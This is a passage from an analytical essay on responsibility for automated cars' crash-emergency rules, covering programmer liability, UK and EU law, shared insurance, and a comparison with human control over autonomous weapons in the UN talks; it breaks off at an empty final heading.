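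Better information could give owners more control over the choice. Before an owner accepts a setting, the car could show what that setting does in a range of simulated crashes and how often a different one would change the outcome. An owner who then chose a setting that endangered motorcyclists would have some control and deserve some of the blame. Many owners would presumably skip the demonstration and keep the default, leaving the manufacturer to choose for them. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) draws on research about how the presentation of options affects decisions, and argues for a hybrid of personal and mandatory settings. The most defensible hybrid would let owners accept more risk for themselves but never shift it to other people. This would preserve the part of Millar's argument that the medical analogy supports. It would need an exception for children and other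 passengers, who haven't agreed to take on the extra risk.

### What can a programmer foresee?

Programmers influence far more of the car's behaviour than any dial could. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), the legal scholar Marta Bo asks when a programmer could be criminally responsible for a death on the road. The main offences are manslaughter and negligent homicide, and it is difficult to show that the programmer caused the death.

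Courts usually begin by asking whether the death would have happened *but for* the person's conduct. This test works well when one person shoots another, but for an automated car it includes far too many people, because the crash might not have happened without the sensor supplier, the people who labelled the training data or the operator who switched the system on.

Legal systems therefore narrow the test, often by asking what the person could foresee. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, asks whether the result of a reckless or negligent person's conduct was within the risk they knew or should have known about. Some German theories ask whether the person created or increased an unlawful risk of the kind the law was meant to prevent. Bo adds the idea of *functional obligations*, the duties that come with a person's role. Programmers should answer only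 for dangers they create through their own work and have the power to avoid.

A harm is within a programmer's control if they could understand and foresee the risk and preventing it was part of their job. Bo presents this test as a legal counterpart to the tracing condition, but it is stricter in one respect. General knowledge of what the system can do isn't enough without a duty to deal with the particular risk.

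Suppose workers at an outside firm labelled some motorcyclists as parked motorcycles, so the car expects the rider in the left lane to stay still. Bo thinks that programmers arguably couldn't foresee an accident caused by incorrect labels and so didn't control it. She accepts that they may eventually know enough about data quality to have a duty of diligence, but assumes they don't yet.

That assumption seems too generous. Anyone who works with large datasets knows that some labels will be wrong, even if a programmer can't know which ones. If 1 label in 200 is wrong, a random check of 1,000 will find about five errors, and has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding none. The risk is therefore foreseeable and easy to measure. It is harder to establish whose job it was to check. If the company never gave anyone the task, each programmer can truthfully say it wasn't their job. A badly organised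 company could then protect its staff from prosecution by leaving their duties vague.

Bo reaches a similar conclusion about dashboards and warnings. A confusing interface may excuse a driver who failed to intervene, but she argues that interfaces fall outside programmers' functional obligations. An investigator therefore has to look for whoever designed the interface. Bo deliberately uses "programmer" to simplify a process that involves many people, and she leaves out the rules on aiding or assisting an offence, which might apply to some of the others.

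Learned behaviour is a harder case. If a neural network swerves in a way nobody intended, Bo would ask whether the programmer could have foreseen that specific risk or whether it came from an unforeseeable interaction with the surroundings. The answer depends on how specifically a court describes the risk. Any engineer can foresee that a trained network will sometimes do something dangerous in an unfamiliar scene, but may not have foreseen that this network would swerve when a motorcycle's headlight was off.

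Testing can turn the general risk into a specific one. If engineers simulate the motorway scene ten thousand times, see the car hit the motorcyclist in a hundred of them and release the car anyway, they have foreseen the risk and accepted it. That looks like recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial risk. If they never simulate the scene, they can't be reckless about its results, but they may be negligent, because negligence covers risks that a person should have noticed. Without the negligence standard, companies could reduce their liability by testing less.

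In Bo's last example, a car obeys every traffic rule but kills a pedestrian who slips and falls into the road. Behaviour that nobody could foresee breaks the causal link between the programmer and the death. She leaves open how much unusual behaviour programmers should anticipate, and whether the law should expect more foresight when the potential victims are human.

We should probably expect more of programmers than of drivers, because programmers are responsible for many more encounters. Suppose that one person in ten million falls into the road just as a car passes. A driver can reasonably ignore the possibility. A fleet that passes people 500 million times a year will meet about 50 such falls, and its programmers can be almost certain of this even though they can't predict a particular fall. They might reasonably make the car slow down or move over when someone is standing beside a van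 on the hard shoulder. If the car did so and still couldn't avoid the person, no one would have done anything wrong.

### Making a company answer

Criminal law focuses on individuals, and the responsible person may be hard to identify when hundreds of people worked on the software. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* avoids part of this problem by giving one company the role of *authorised self-driving entity* before the vehicle goes into use. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. It then has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally, to a standard at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

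If the vehicle does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the regulator can fine the company, require it to make changes or provide redress, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits an offence if it gives the regulator false or misleading safety information or withholds required information. The offence is more serious if it leads to a death or serious injury.

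For an emergency rule, this scheme's main advantage is that the company can't blame the labelling contractor or the team that designed the dashboard, or wait for a crash to find out who was in charge of what. But the tracing condition requires a human who understands the system, and a company can formally accept responsibility while none of its managers knows how its cars treat motorcyclists. The Act makes such ignorance riskier but doesn't rule it out. No company holds the role yet, because the scheme isn't fully in force.

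The European Union's *Product Liability Directive*, adopted in 2024, takes a different approach. It requires a manufacturer to compensate people injured by a defective product even if nobody at the company was careless. Software now clearly counts as a product, including later updates. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must also consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after it goes on sale.

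The victim still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, so the victim's lawyer might be the first outsider to see a car's emergency rules. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume a defect. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

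If the automated car in the motorway example brakes at once and hits the stopped car at 41 km/h, an injured person would probably struggle to show that the braking was defective, since no car could have stopped in 40 m with the grip available. They might do better to argue that the car was following the vehicle ahead too closely. A motorcyclist would have a much stronger claim if hit by a car whose maker had given its own customer a weight of 3, because people outside a car are surely entitled to expect that its maker hasn't decided to count them for less.

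The manufacturer has a defence if the best scientific and technical knowledge available at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, though member states may exclude this defence in some cases. The test is more objective than Bo's, because it doesn't matter what a particular programmer knew or whose job it was to check. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. Cars already on the road remain under the 1985 directive, which didn't settle whether software was a product.

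### Rules made by the state

A legislature can forbid an emergency rule for every manufacturer at once and protect people who will never buy an automated car. But forbidding clear abuses is easier than prescribing the right answer. German law bans weighting people by personal characteristics yet leaves many choices between lives open. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, calls the German law's treatment of moral dilemmas a "(non-)regulation".

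Gogoll and Müller want the state to go further and require every car to minimise harm. Bracanović objects that the state would then be using some people merely as a means of saving others, just as selfish owners would. He also doubts that the policy would minimise harm. He compares it to the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them for their organs. Each death would save at least two lives, but the fear and distress might outweigh the benefit.

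The comparison seems overdrawn because the healthy person in the lottery was in no danger until the computer chose them, whereas people on a road already face some risk from every passing car. A mandatory rule would also mostly be used to reduce small risks, not to select victims. The objection is much stronger against a rule that would make a car leave its lane and hit someone it would otherwise have missed.

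Bracanović prefers cars with no ethics settings, meaning no programmed rules for choosing one human life over another. A state could ban such rules, but the car's ordinary planner or its training would still determine what the car did in the motorway example. A useful ban would therefore have to cover how the car behaves as well as its written rules, for example by limiting how often it may endanger someone outside its lane in a standard set of simulations.

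Brad Templeton, a software engineer who advised Google on its self-driving cars, suggested on Robohub that companies should refer difficult cases to a panel of policymakers. He thought companies would gladly do so because they don't want to make these decisions or be accountable for mistakes. The panel's members wouldn't bear personal responsibility either. This is a weakness if someone is supposed to answer for the rule, because the company could point to the panel and the panel could point to its procedures. Templeton also warned that neural networks disrupt any plan to write such rules in advance.

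Regulators have considerable authority over emergency rules but less control, because they depend on the manufacturer's evidence about how the software behaves. They can gain more control by running their own tests and investigating crashes. Until they do, an official who approves a safety case may have only the manufacturer's assurance that its cars treat motorcyclists acceptably.

### Sharing the cost of the risk

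Some injuries will still occur through no fault of any programmer, company or regulator. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin propose a way to pay for them. They first argue that users should not be blamed for failing to intervene unless they had a real chance to do so. They consider it a kind of defamation to call someone a careless killer when that person could have done nothing.

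Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also reject holding each user financially responsible for whatever their own car does, because this makes too much depend on luck. Users choose to travel in a machine that might injure others, and they benefit from the journey, which could justify making them responsible. But two people may own the same model and drive the same distance with the same care. If only one of their cars hits a motorcyclist, its owner has imposed no greater risk than the other.

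They conclude that users should share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. If a million cars cause 50 crashes a year at €2 million each, the shared cost is €100 per car a year, whereas an owner who had to pay for their own car's crash would probably be ruined. The contribution could rise with distance travelled, since more travel imposes more risk. Contissa and colleagues would similarly expect higher premiums for people who choose a selfish setting.

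The argument justifies charging users even though they did not control the crash. Its main weakness is that manufacturers have less reason to improve their cars if customers pay the full cost of crashes. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals with this by letting an insurer that has compensated a victim recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, including a manufacturer.

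None of this closes a responsibility gap, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin don't claim it does, since they propose financial responsibility, not blame. In *Ethics and Self-driving Cars* (2016), Santoni de Sio calls for legal schemes that prevent such gaps in both criminal law and the law of compensation. Shared insurance and product liability deal only with compensation. Bo's account can close the gap for risks that somebody foresaw, or should have foreseen, and had a duty to prevent. The British scheme could close more of it if the company also ensures that a particular person understands the emergency rules and expects to answer for them. Insurance can't close the gap, because the motorcyclist would receive the same payment whether the car swerved after an unforeseeable sensor fault or because a manager had approved a weight of 3.

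## Why are emergency rules compared with weapons targeting?

A manufacturer that writes an emergency rule decides how a car will act in a crash that may happen years later, involving people it knows nothing about. Armed forces do something similar when they activate an *autonomous weapon system*, a weapon that then selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In both cases, people decide in advance and a machine applies their decision to whoever is there, perhaps too fast for anyone to step in. The weapons debate has produced more detailed answers about how far in advance a human may decide and still be in control.

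### How armed forces choose a target

Suppose a commander's *objective* is to protect aircraft from an enemy's missiles. Intelligence staff look for something whose destruction would help, such as a radar that guides the missiles, and check that it is what it appears to be (*identification*). The *legal assessment* covers whether the radar is a lawful military target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The commander then gives *authorisation*, and a crew carries out the *attack*.

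The crew can *abort* an attack until they release the weapon, and with some weapons even after release. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires them to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

Control over targeting is the extent to which humans decide what is attacked and can stop the attack. When an ordinary guided bomb is aimed at a radar, somebody has chosen that particular radar. An autonomous weapon might instead circle over an area for an hour and dive at any radar that switches on. The commander has chosen the area and the type of target, but nobody may know beforehand which radar the weapon will hit.

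The table compares the same steps with the motorway example, in which a car comes upon a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead with a motorcyclist on its left.

| Step | Guided bomb | Circling weapon | Car in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Commander | Commander | Manufacturer, within the law |
| Identification | Staff and crew | Weapon's sensors | Car's sensors |
| Legal assessment | For this radar | For a type of target in one area | For all approved roads |
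| Authorisation | For this attack | When the commander activates the weapon | When the manufacturer releases the software and the operator switches it on |
| Action | Crew | Weapon | Car |
| Chance to abort | Crew, until release or later | A supervisor, if there is one | Operator, within about two seconds |

### How close to the attack must a human decide?

Peter Asaro, the philosopher who wants a human to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that killing can be justified only by a judgement about the particular case. He compares this to a court, which may not convict someone without considering their case. He holds that software can follow a procedure but cannot make such a judgement, so commanders may not delegate it. On this view, the circling weapon would be unacceptable if its attacks could kill people, however carefully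 the commander had chosen the area.

Mark Roorda, a researcher in military law, emphasizes human decisions made much earlier. His *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015) describes a six-phase cycle that runs from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the results. People do much of the legally important work before a weapon is launched. Planners who understand how the weapon behaves can control its effects by restricting where and for how long it operates, without approving every strike. They shouldn't use the weapon if they can't predict its effects well enough.

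Much of this disagreement concerns what can change between the planners' assessment and the strike. If a school bus parks beside the radar forty minutes after launch, the assessment is out of date, and a person who looked just before the strike could still call it off. Planners who follow Roorda's approach would have to use the weapon only where and when a bus is very unlikely to turn up. But Asaro would reject the weapon even if its planners had predicted everything correctly.

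Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini reject a single standard for all weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), they want human control to catch the machine's mistakes, to ensure that somebody can answer for an attack, and to keep decisions about people's lives with moral agents. How much control this takes depends on the weapon, its task and its surroundings. They work with a scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

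1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects the target and attacks unless a human vetoes this within a limited time.
5. A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

The stricter levels would apply by default, and states could agree on exceptions. For example, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles might operate at level 4 because there is little time for approval and the targets are objects.

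The automated car in the motorway example is formally at level 4, since its operator may brake or steer, but in practice it is close to level 5. A car whose operator has no time to decide can't meet Asaro's condition. Roorda's approach is easier for a manufacturer to follow, but still harder than it is for his planners, who know the area and roughly the hour. A carmaker's engineers have to plan for every approved motorway over the life of the car.

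### American policy and the UN talks

American policy is flexible like the third position, but it has no strict default. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend ships and bases.

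The United States said in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and may differ even between functions of one weapon. It also distinguished judgement from control, since an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the weapon recommends may control it in a sense but exercises hardly any judgement. Critics made the same complaint about keeping a human "in the loop", but here it supports a standard that lets people exercise their judgement long before an attack.

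The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block them. In September 2025, delegates were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

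The expert group's draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, a weapon can still meet this description if an operator has set the parameters of the target. If the same description applied to cars, a car would not stop being autonomous in an emergency just because engineers had written its rules.

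The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the group's chair said the report required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to decide its form. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase about control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript.

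Before the review conference met in Geneva in November, campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

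The expert group can now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). There is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, and the phrase "human control" has broad support partly because governments can interpret it differently. The talks therefore offer little to borrow as a standard for cars beyond the phrase itself, since there is little agreement on how close to the attack the human must be.

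### Air defence crews with little real control

Some weapons have worked at level 4 for decades, and their record shows that a human veto can provide little control. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined automated and autonomous features in 28 air defence systems, which detect and shoot down aircraft and missiles, in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They also studied several cases in which such systems destroyed the wrong aircraft. They found that automation had turned operators from active controllers into supervisors. The operators often didn't understand how the system reached its assessments, knew too little about the situation outside to question them, and had too little time to deliberate.

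One of the clearest cases is from March 2003, when an American Patriot battery near the Kuwait-Iraq border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, so the soldiers believed they were under attack. A British military inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

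A human made a decision close to this attack, which is a problem for the view that closeness is enough. Asaro could fairly reply that the soldiers didn't exercise the considered judgement he requires. Bode and Watts chose cases that had gone wrong, so their study can't show how often operators prevent mistakes, but it is still good evidence that a right to intervene may be of little use, even to trained people who are watching a screen. The Patriot crew had about thirty times as long to respond as the Level 3 operator in the motorway example and, unlike that operator, weren't reading a message on a phone.

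### Cars that prefer one collision to another

The philosopher Patrick Lin compared emergency rules with weapons targeting in a 2014 article for *Wired*. *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (Lin, 2016) develops the comparison in more detail. Lin starts from the claim that some crashes are unavoidable, so cars will need *crash-optimisation* as well as crash avoidance. By this he means choosing the action likely to do the least harm.

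Suppose a car has to hit one of two vehicles. If its manufacturer wants to protect the car's own occupants, the car should hit the lighter vehicle, such as a Mini or a motorcycle. If the manufacturer wants to protect other people, the car should hit the sturdier one, such as a Volvo SUV, whose occupants are more likely to survive. Either way, the manufacturer has programmed the car to hit one kind of vehicle over another, which Lin thinks "very much resembles a targeting algorithm". In the second case, the Volvo's owner bears the risk of being hit without having done anything wrong, perhaps because they chose a safe car.

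His second case has two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without. The car's occupants run about the same risk whichever one it hits, but the rider without a helmet is more likely to die, so a car that minimises harm should hit the rider with the helmet. Suppose a collision kills 60 per cent of riders with helmets and 90 per cent of those without. The table gives the expected deaths in 100 crashes of this kind.

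| Car's rule | Deaths with helmet | Deaths without helmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Minimise harm | 60 | 0 | **60** |

Minimising harm saves 15 lives but doubles the number of deaths among helmeted riders. A planner that gives everyone equal weight will produce this result even if no engineer writes a rule about helmets, provided its sensors can detect helmets and its estimate of harm accounts for them.

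Lin worries that some riders might stop wearing helmets and that buyers might avoid brands known for safety. This seems unlikely while such dilemmas are rare, because a helmet also protects its wearer in ordinary crashes. But his complaint about fairness doesn't depend on how riders respond.

Lin also stresses the difference between a reflex and a plan. In Stanford CIS's *Your Car May Be Programmed to Kill You*, he contrasts pedestrians struck because a driver reacted badly with pedestrians struck because somebody programmed a car to target them or put them at greater risk. In another of his examples, a car is waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it. A truck is about to hit the car from behind, so the car turns out of the way, as programmed, and the truck kills two of the children. A driver who did the same in a panic might be forgiven. Lin thinks a programmer who wrote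 the rule a year earlier could be accused of premeditated homicide if she foresaw the result, or of gross negligence if she didn't.

These alternatives are too stark. A programmer can reasonably adopt a rule for avoiding rear-end collisions, knowing it will occasionally do harm, because it prevents far more. Still, Lin is right that the programmer has time to think about the children and the driver doesn't, so it is fair to expect more of the programmer.

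Lin's comparison depends on the moral premise that sorting possible victims by kind in advance is enough to make a rule like targeting, even if nobody wants the collision. It also depends on the factual premise that cars do sort people this way, either by explicit instruction or through their weights and estimates of harm. No manufacturer appears to have said that its cars take account of helmets or brands. But a car that gives its own customer a weight of 3 would come close to Lin's description, because it would accept a greater danger to a motorcyclist to spare its customer a smaller one.

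### Lethal decisions made in advance

Lin compares automated cars with weapons to warn carmakers that they could face the kind of backlash campaigners have organised against "killer robots" if they don't appear to take ethics seriously. Two law professors, Anderson and Waxman (2015), use the same comparison to make autonomous weapons look less exceptional. Their paper, *Similar Ethical Dilemmas for Autonomous Weapon Systems and Autonomous Self-Driving Cars*, discusses a car that must either hit a school bus or drive into a wall, probably killing its own occupants.

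A human driver would hardly have time to weigh the lives on each side, and American tort law doesn't require drivers to sacrifice themselves. A manufacturer can weigh those lives beforehand and program the car to hit the wall. Anderson and Waxman conclude that some of the dilemmas that trouble people about autonomous weapons, such as whether a machine may kill a few people to save many, also arise for makers of other autonomous systems, who will have to deal with them even if only by ignoring them. In an earlier paper with Daniel Reisner, they pointed out that automated landing systems in aircraft already make decisions every day that can have life-and-death consequences, and that people are comfortable with this.

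That conclusion is modest. It requires only that a program can determine a lethal outcome in advance in both settings, and the planner in the motorway example shows that it can. But Anderson and Waxman also predict that people who routinely trust self-driving cars may demand similar technology to reduce the harms of war. They regard this as largely a question of whether the systems work, and how well. Their prediction assumes that reliability is what mainly matters when a machine kills. Asaro rejects that assumption, because he would object even to a perfectly accurate weapon.

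### Do the same objections apply to both?

In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) makes the broadest claim, that almost every argument against autonomous weapons also works against automated vehicles. He finds it striking that philosophers tend to treat the same problem as a reason to ban the weapons but as something to solve in the cars.

One of his examples is the risk of malfunction, hacking and theft. A faulty or hacked car can also kill innocent people, and it might injure dozens if it hit a crowd, but few people would stop developing cars for that reason. He even suggests that weapons may be safer than cars because they would operate only in militarised zones, but that is hard to believe when wars are fought in cities.

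Critics also doubt that a weapon could distinguish soldiers from civilians or recognise that an enemy is surrendering. Dombrovszki replies that driving in a city is no easier. A car must interpret a police officer's hand signals, expect pedestrians where they shouldn't be and allow for drivers who break the rules. He admits this comparison is speculation. Robotaxis have since shown that software can cope with much city traffic, but this is weak evidence that weapons could cope with battlefields.

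Both debates involve a similar responsibility gap. After an unlawful attack, the programmers may say that they couldn't predict what a learning system would do, and the commander may have known even less than they did. After a road crash, the manufacturer and the owner can make similar excuses. An army might even put software written for cars into infantry vehicles without the programmers knowing.

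Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raise another objection, arguing that a machine cannot act for moral reasons and that nobody should kill without them. They compare an autonomous weapon to a soldier who obeys the laws of war but is indifferent to the suffering he causes. Dombrovszki answers that a car choosing between two possible victims does not act for moral reasons either.

The remaining objection is that countries with autonomous weapons will go to war more readily, because they risk fewer of their own soldiers. Dombrovszki compares the weapons with gunpowder, steam power and nuclear arms, which also gave some countries a temporary advantage. He makes no comparison with cars, and it is hard to see what one would be. So by his own account, the comparison with cars covers four of the five objections, which he describes as "almost every" objection.

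Dombrovszki concludes that, without a morally relevant difference between automated vehicles and autonomous weapons, people should either welcome both or reject both. For this to follow, the same objections must apply to each technology and have about the same force once people weigh them against the benefits. A risk of malfunction might be worth accepting in a car that prevents many ordinary crashes but not in a weapon whose benefits are less certain. Dombrovszki accepts that the decision depends on the balance of risks and benefits, and he thinks the military benefits are similarly large, but he says little to support this.

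His argument also leaves open which attitude should change. Someone who accepts it could worry less about weapons, or could decide that carmakers have faced too little scrutiny and should have to show which human made the decision and what that person knew, as armed forces increasingly must.

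## Where does the comparison with weapons fail?

Automated vehicles and autonomous weapons have several morally relevant differences, but Dombrovszki's all-or-nothing conclusion depends on there being none. The differences concerning purpose, frequency, liability, the lack of a neutral option and criminal law come from published work. Those concerning timing, exposure and human intervention, and the replies without a named author, are inferences from how cars and weapons operate.

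### What the plan requires

A weapon's plan fails unless the weapon hits something, so a commander gains nothing by launching a circling weapon that never finds a radar. A car's plan, by contrast, works best if the car hits nobody. Dombrovszki reports that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser rely on a version of this difference when they point out that people build automated vehicles for peaceful purposes, even if the vehicles sometimes make lethal decisions. Scheutz and Malle, who study which robot decisions ordinary people find acceptable, similarly observe that a car carries no weapons and has no lethal purpose, although its physical structure enables it to kill.

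One test of the difference is whether the plan would go better or worse without the victim. In the invented planner figures for the motorway example, a car that gives its customer a weight of 3 swerves towards the motorcyclist at a cost of 0.38. Without the motorcyclist, the cost of that swerve falls to zero. The motorcyclist is therefore an obstacle to the car's plan, whereas the weapon's plan has no purpose without the radar. Philosophers distinguish in the same way between harming someone as a *means* and as a *side effect*, and many think that the first needs a much stronger justification.

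Dombrovszki replies that in a just war, the purpose of an autonomous weapon is to protect innocent civilians and bring peace sooner. That may be the final aim, but the weapon still works by striking targets, whereas an automated car is meant to avoid collisions.

A rule that favours hitting one class of vehicle is a harder case. In Lin's example, a car that must hit either a Mini or a Volvo chooses the Volvo, because its occupants are more likely to survive. If the Volvo weren't there, the car would steer into the gap and nobody would get hurt. Although the rule selects a victim, the car doesn't need one to avoid the Mini. The Volvo's owner can therefore complain that the rule is unfair, but not that the car used them to achieve something.

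A small change to the example removes this defence. Suppose a car's brakes fail on a hill above a crowded crossing, and its planner steers into the back of an occupied Volvo to stop the car before it reaches the crossing. This plan works only if the car hits the Volvo, so the comparison with targeting holds in this case.

A planner that only adds up expected harm treats the two Volvo cases the same way, so a manufacturer that wanted to forbid the second would need a separate rule. The manufacturer could look for such cases by rerunning simulated crashes with each road user removed in turn. If removing someone makes the best available outcome worse, the car may be using that person as a means.

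The law of war's rule on harm to bystanders is a closer parallel than its rules on targeting. Commanders who attack a radar may expect to kill civilians nearby, whose deaths contribute nothing to the attack. The law permits the attack only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A manufacturer that accepts some risk to motorcyclists makes a similar judgement.

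### Nobody on the road is a lawful target

Soldiers may lawfully attack enemy combatants, except those who are surrendering, wounded or otherwise out of the fight. Philosophers call a person *liable* to harm if something they have done means that harming them does not wrong them. No road user is liable to a deliberate collision, not even a driver who has stopped in the road after carelessly running out of fuel, or a drunk driver coming the wrong way. Their fault might justify letting more of an unavoidable risk fall on them, but it would never justify steering at the drunk driver when the next lane is empty.

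An autonomous weapon can kill someone and still have worked exactly as it should, whereas a car that kills someone has at best avoided a worse outcome. The weapon also has to distinguish people whom soldiers may attack from those they may not, while the car has to detect everyone so that it can avoid them all.

This difference can also count in favour of weapons. Dombrovszki argues that a comparison of lethal decisions should include only the accidental killing of non-combatants, because combatants are legitimate targets. If 4 of a weapon's 100 lethal strikes kill civilians, he would compare only those 4 with the deaths that cars cause.

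The philosopher Jeff McMahan rejects the view that all combatants are liable to attack. He argues that soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose their right not to be attacked. If he is right, many lawful killings in war also wrong the victim, and the moral difference between a soldier and a motorcyclist is smaller than the legal one.

A combatant who is liable to attack might still object to being killed by a machine. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, accept that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a machine or a human kills a combatant. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only in relation to other humans, who can understand the value of a life. This argument doesn't apply to road users such as motorcyclists, because they haven't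 given up that right at all.

### A moving car cannot hold fire

If a weapon's software can't tell a military lorry from a school bus, the weapon can usually leave the vehicle alone. The law of war relies on this option. Additional Protocol I, for example, requires attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one.

The car in the motorway example has no such option, because doing nothing means hitting the stopped car at full speed. Scheutz and Malle describe a similar dilemma, in which a car must strike a pedestrian, endanger its own driver or risk killing people in oncoming traffic.

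A ban on emergency rules would have limited effect because a car in an emergency has no neutral option. When a government bans autonomous weapons, its soldiers can still attack by other means or not attack at all. Banning emergency rules would only leave the choice to the car's ordinary planning software.

A manufacturer could perhaps treat braking in lane as the neutral option and require a justification for every swerve, much as a soldier must justify opening fire. This seems a sensible default, but it isn't neutral for the person in the stopped car, whose expected harm in the invented figures is 0.15 if the automated vehicle brakes and zero if it swerves.

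The contrast is also much weaker for defensive weapons. If a missile is approaching a ship at 300 m/s and the radar detects it 6 km away, the crew have 20 seconds to respond, and they may die if they hold fire. Their position is closer to the car's than to that of a commander deciding whether to launch a circling weapon. The manufacturer has something like the option to hold fire only before an emergency, when it can make the car drive more slowly or leave a longer gap.

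### Who chooses the moment, and who is in danger

A commander normally chooses the target or the area, and can wait for a better moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a demanding list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon:

- its range, accuracy and explosive power, and whether civilians may be present
- whether it can comply with the law in that particular place
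- whether the mission may require closer human supervision
- whether the general's staff could switch it off immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take control of it
- how well trained its human operators are.

The operator of a Level 3 car chooses a destination, a departure time and whether to switch the system on. They could probably answer only a couple of the equivalents of a commander's questions about a weapon, such as whether the system is approved for this road and how to switch it off. They can't time the trip so that they reach the stopped car after the motorcyclist has passed. The engineers know the emergency rule but not the particular situation in which it will apply. A commander can at least consider the weapon and the circumstances together before using it, whereas nobody considers the car's emergency rule alongside the circumstances until the emergency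 has begun.

Commanders may not do much better in practice. Saxon thinks autonomous weapons would add to the demands on a general's "already taxed mental capacity", and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that official procedures alone would let commanders assess everything on the list.

Weapons programmers can be involved closer to a specific attack than carmakers are to a specific emergency. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo notes that programmers may have to change a weapon's target parameters shortly before or during an operation. They might then be able to foresee the risks of that attack. Carmakers also update their software, but for a whole fleet rather than for a particular encounter on a motorway.

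Unlike most commanders, the car's occupant may also be among the victims. *Driving on autopilot*, a teaching edition of Bonnefon and colleagues' survey paper, illustrates this. Occupants therefore have a personal stake in the emergency rule, and arguably a right to know what it is before they get in.

The person who sets the rule is not in the car. An engineer who gives customers a weight of 3 is about as far from danger as a commander in a distant headquarters. Some soldiers are also exposed, such as an air defence crew who believe a missile is coming towards them. Exposure to danger is therefore a good reason not to treat the occupant as a commander, but it does little to distinguish the manufacturer from one.

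### Human vetoes and late takeovers

A person who vetoes a weapon's attack can only stop it, but a driver who takes over a car replaces one manoeuvre with another.

Suppose a weapon proposes 1,000 attacks, 20 of them on the wrong target, and an exhausted crew blocks 100 at random. The number of wrong attacks falls to 18 on average. Vetoes can't raise the number above 20, however badly the crew chooses them.

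Now suppose that automated cars face 1,000 emergencies and choose the worse manoeuvre in 20 of them. Their operators take over late in 100 emergencies, again at random, and choose the worse manoeuvre in 40 of those. The expected number of bad choices is

900 × 0.02 + 40 = 58,

nearly three times as many as if nobody had intervened. The motorway operator who looks up and steers left would be one of the 40.

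Vetoes can do harm too. The exhausted crew also blocked about 98 correct attacks, and if the weapon was shooting down missiles, people on their own side may have died as a result. Drivers do not intervene at random, since an attentive one may see something the car has missed.

These replies show that a veto can do harm and a takeover can help, but not that the two are equivalent. Campaigners who want a human to be able to veto every attack can reasonably expect the veto to spare some civilians, even if the humans are not very good at using it. But a regulator who gave car operators an unrestricted override during two-second emergencies might increase injuries.

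### Negligence on the road and in war

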